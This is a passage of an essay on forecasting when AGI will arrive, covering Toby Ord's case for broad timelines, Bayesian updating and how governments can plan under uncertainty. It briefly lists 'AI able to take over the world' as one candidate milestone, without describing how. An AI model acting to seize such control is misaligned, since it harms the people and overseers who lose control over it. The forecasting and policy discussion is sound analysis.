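Ord gives two reasons for using a wide range of dates. Informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone with a narrow range must assume that the others are almost certainly wrong. The experts' own ranges are also wide, although news coverage usually leaves them out. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond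 2050. He has since moved his dates earlier. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which is the kind of pooling described above.

He therefore warns against quoting a forecast without its error bars and against dismissing experts who disagree. He writes that when a forecaster says "four years", most people hear "between 3 and 5 years" and start complaining as soon as the four years are up. A commenter on his essay suggested reporting the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American colleges do for the test scores of admitted students.

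Ord's argument from disagreement is strongest when the people who disagree are about equally well informed. A researcher who has studied the question for years is better informed about it than one who had never considered it before an interview, even if both are excellent scientists. But the argument also applies to skeptics, because someone who expects AGI in a thousand years has to explain why all the people who expect it within twenty are almost certainly wrong.

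Critics can object that a wide range makes it easy to do nothing. A minister who hears that AI might transform the world next year or in fifty years may plan for whichever date is more convenient. Ord expects some ministers to do that, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Conversely, a commenter on the forum LessWrong's copy of *Broad Timelines* complained that AI companies use "this could be coming soon" to justify pushing the technology forward. Both are misuses of the forecast rather than errors in it, since a 20% chance of an eruption is a good reason to prepare an evacuation plan.

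A more serious objection is that a forecaster who gives almost every year some chance may never feel a need to revise, because hardly any outcome will look like a mistake. But an uncertain forecaster should revise more readily than a confident one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 60% chance that it is on a slow one, then sees a result three times as likely on the fast path. The forecaster should raise the chance of the fast path to 67%. Someone who started at 95% should raise it only to 98%.

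Ord gave his median of 2038 in early 2026 and repeated it that July. Since then, AI has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Someone who adopted Ord's range in the spring should probably have shifted some probability toward its early years by now, or have a reason for not doing so. How much to shift depends on whether they think these results bear on all intellectual work or mainly on work that a computer can check.

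The milestone may also be too loose. Ord's examples include AI able to take over the world, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled technological progress. The LessWrong commenters argued over whether these would arrive at nearly the same time or years apart. Ord replied to a similar complaint on another forum that if the milestone is defined precisely, for example as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, forecasters end up estimating how hard the last 1% will be, which has little to do with when society needs to be ready. Both points seem right, so it is probably best to forecast several precise milestones and judge separately what each would mean.

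### Planning for several futures

Planners often don't need to know which expert's date is right. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 5%. The four experts' pooled forecast is well above 5% with or without the skeptic, and it is still 8% without the five-year expert. Only a planner who relied solely on the longest forecasts would reject the measure. Further argument about the skeptic's weight would therefore not change this decision, though it could change one with a break-even point of 28%.

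Sarma and colleagues recommend this general approach to governments, advising them to treat forecasts as descriptions of futures to prepare for rather than as dates to plan around. Military planners already do this when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, are useful under almost any timeline. Others make sense only if AGI is near, and officials should state that assumption openly so that they know when to reconsider.

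Timing should also depend on the kind of risk. Security measures should begin as soon as someone demonstrates that an AI has a dangerous ability, because an AI that can help design a pathogen is a threat even before it goes on sale. Governments can hold off on launching programs for displaced workers until there are measured effects on jobs, but they need years to create the necessary funding and agencies, so that work has to start earlier.

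Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make planners reconsider the assumption that AGI is far away, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both have come closer since their review appeared in March 2026. OpenAI's agents, for example, now complete almost half of the short research tasks they are given. That isn't half of all AI research, but a planner who adopted the second sign in the spring should already be deciding how to measure it. Sarma and colleagues don't recommend automatic responses, because AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and people argued each time about what they meant.

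Preparing too early can also do harm. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions never attempted as a result. This is why Sarma and colleagues don't advise planning only for the earliest date. Some commenters on Ord's essay would put more weight on early arrival than he does. One, who gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, argued that most people should work on short timelines because early arrival is riskier and easier to plan for concretely. Ord agrees that governments pay too little attention to early arrival, but he thinks AI safety specialists may be neglecting slow projects. By his numbers, a book that takes five years to have an effect has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value.

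RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that American policymakers have often foreseen a trend but failed to plan for its most difficult consequences, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset their hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping as many options open as possible. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down.

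Such plans work best when AGI arrives late enough for governments to finish them. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can complete quickly.
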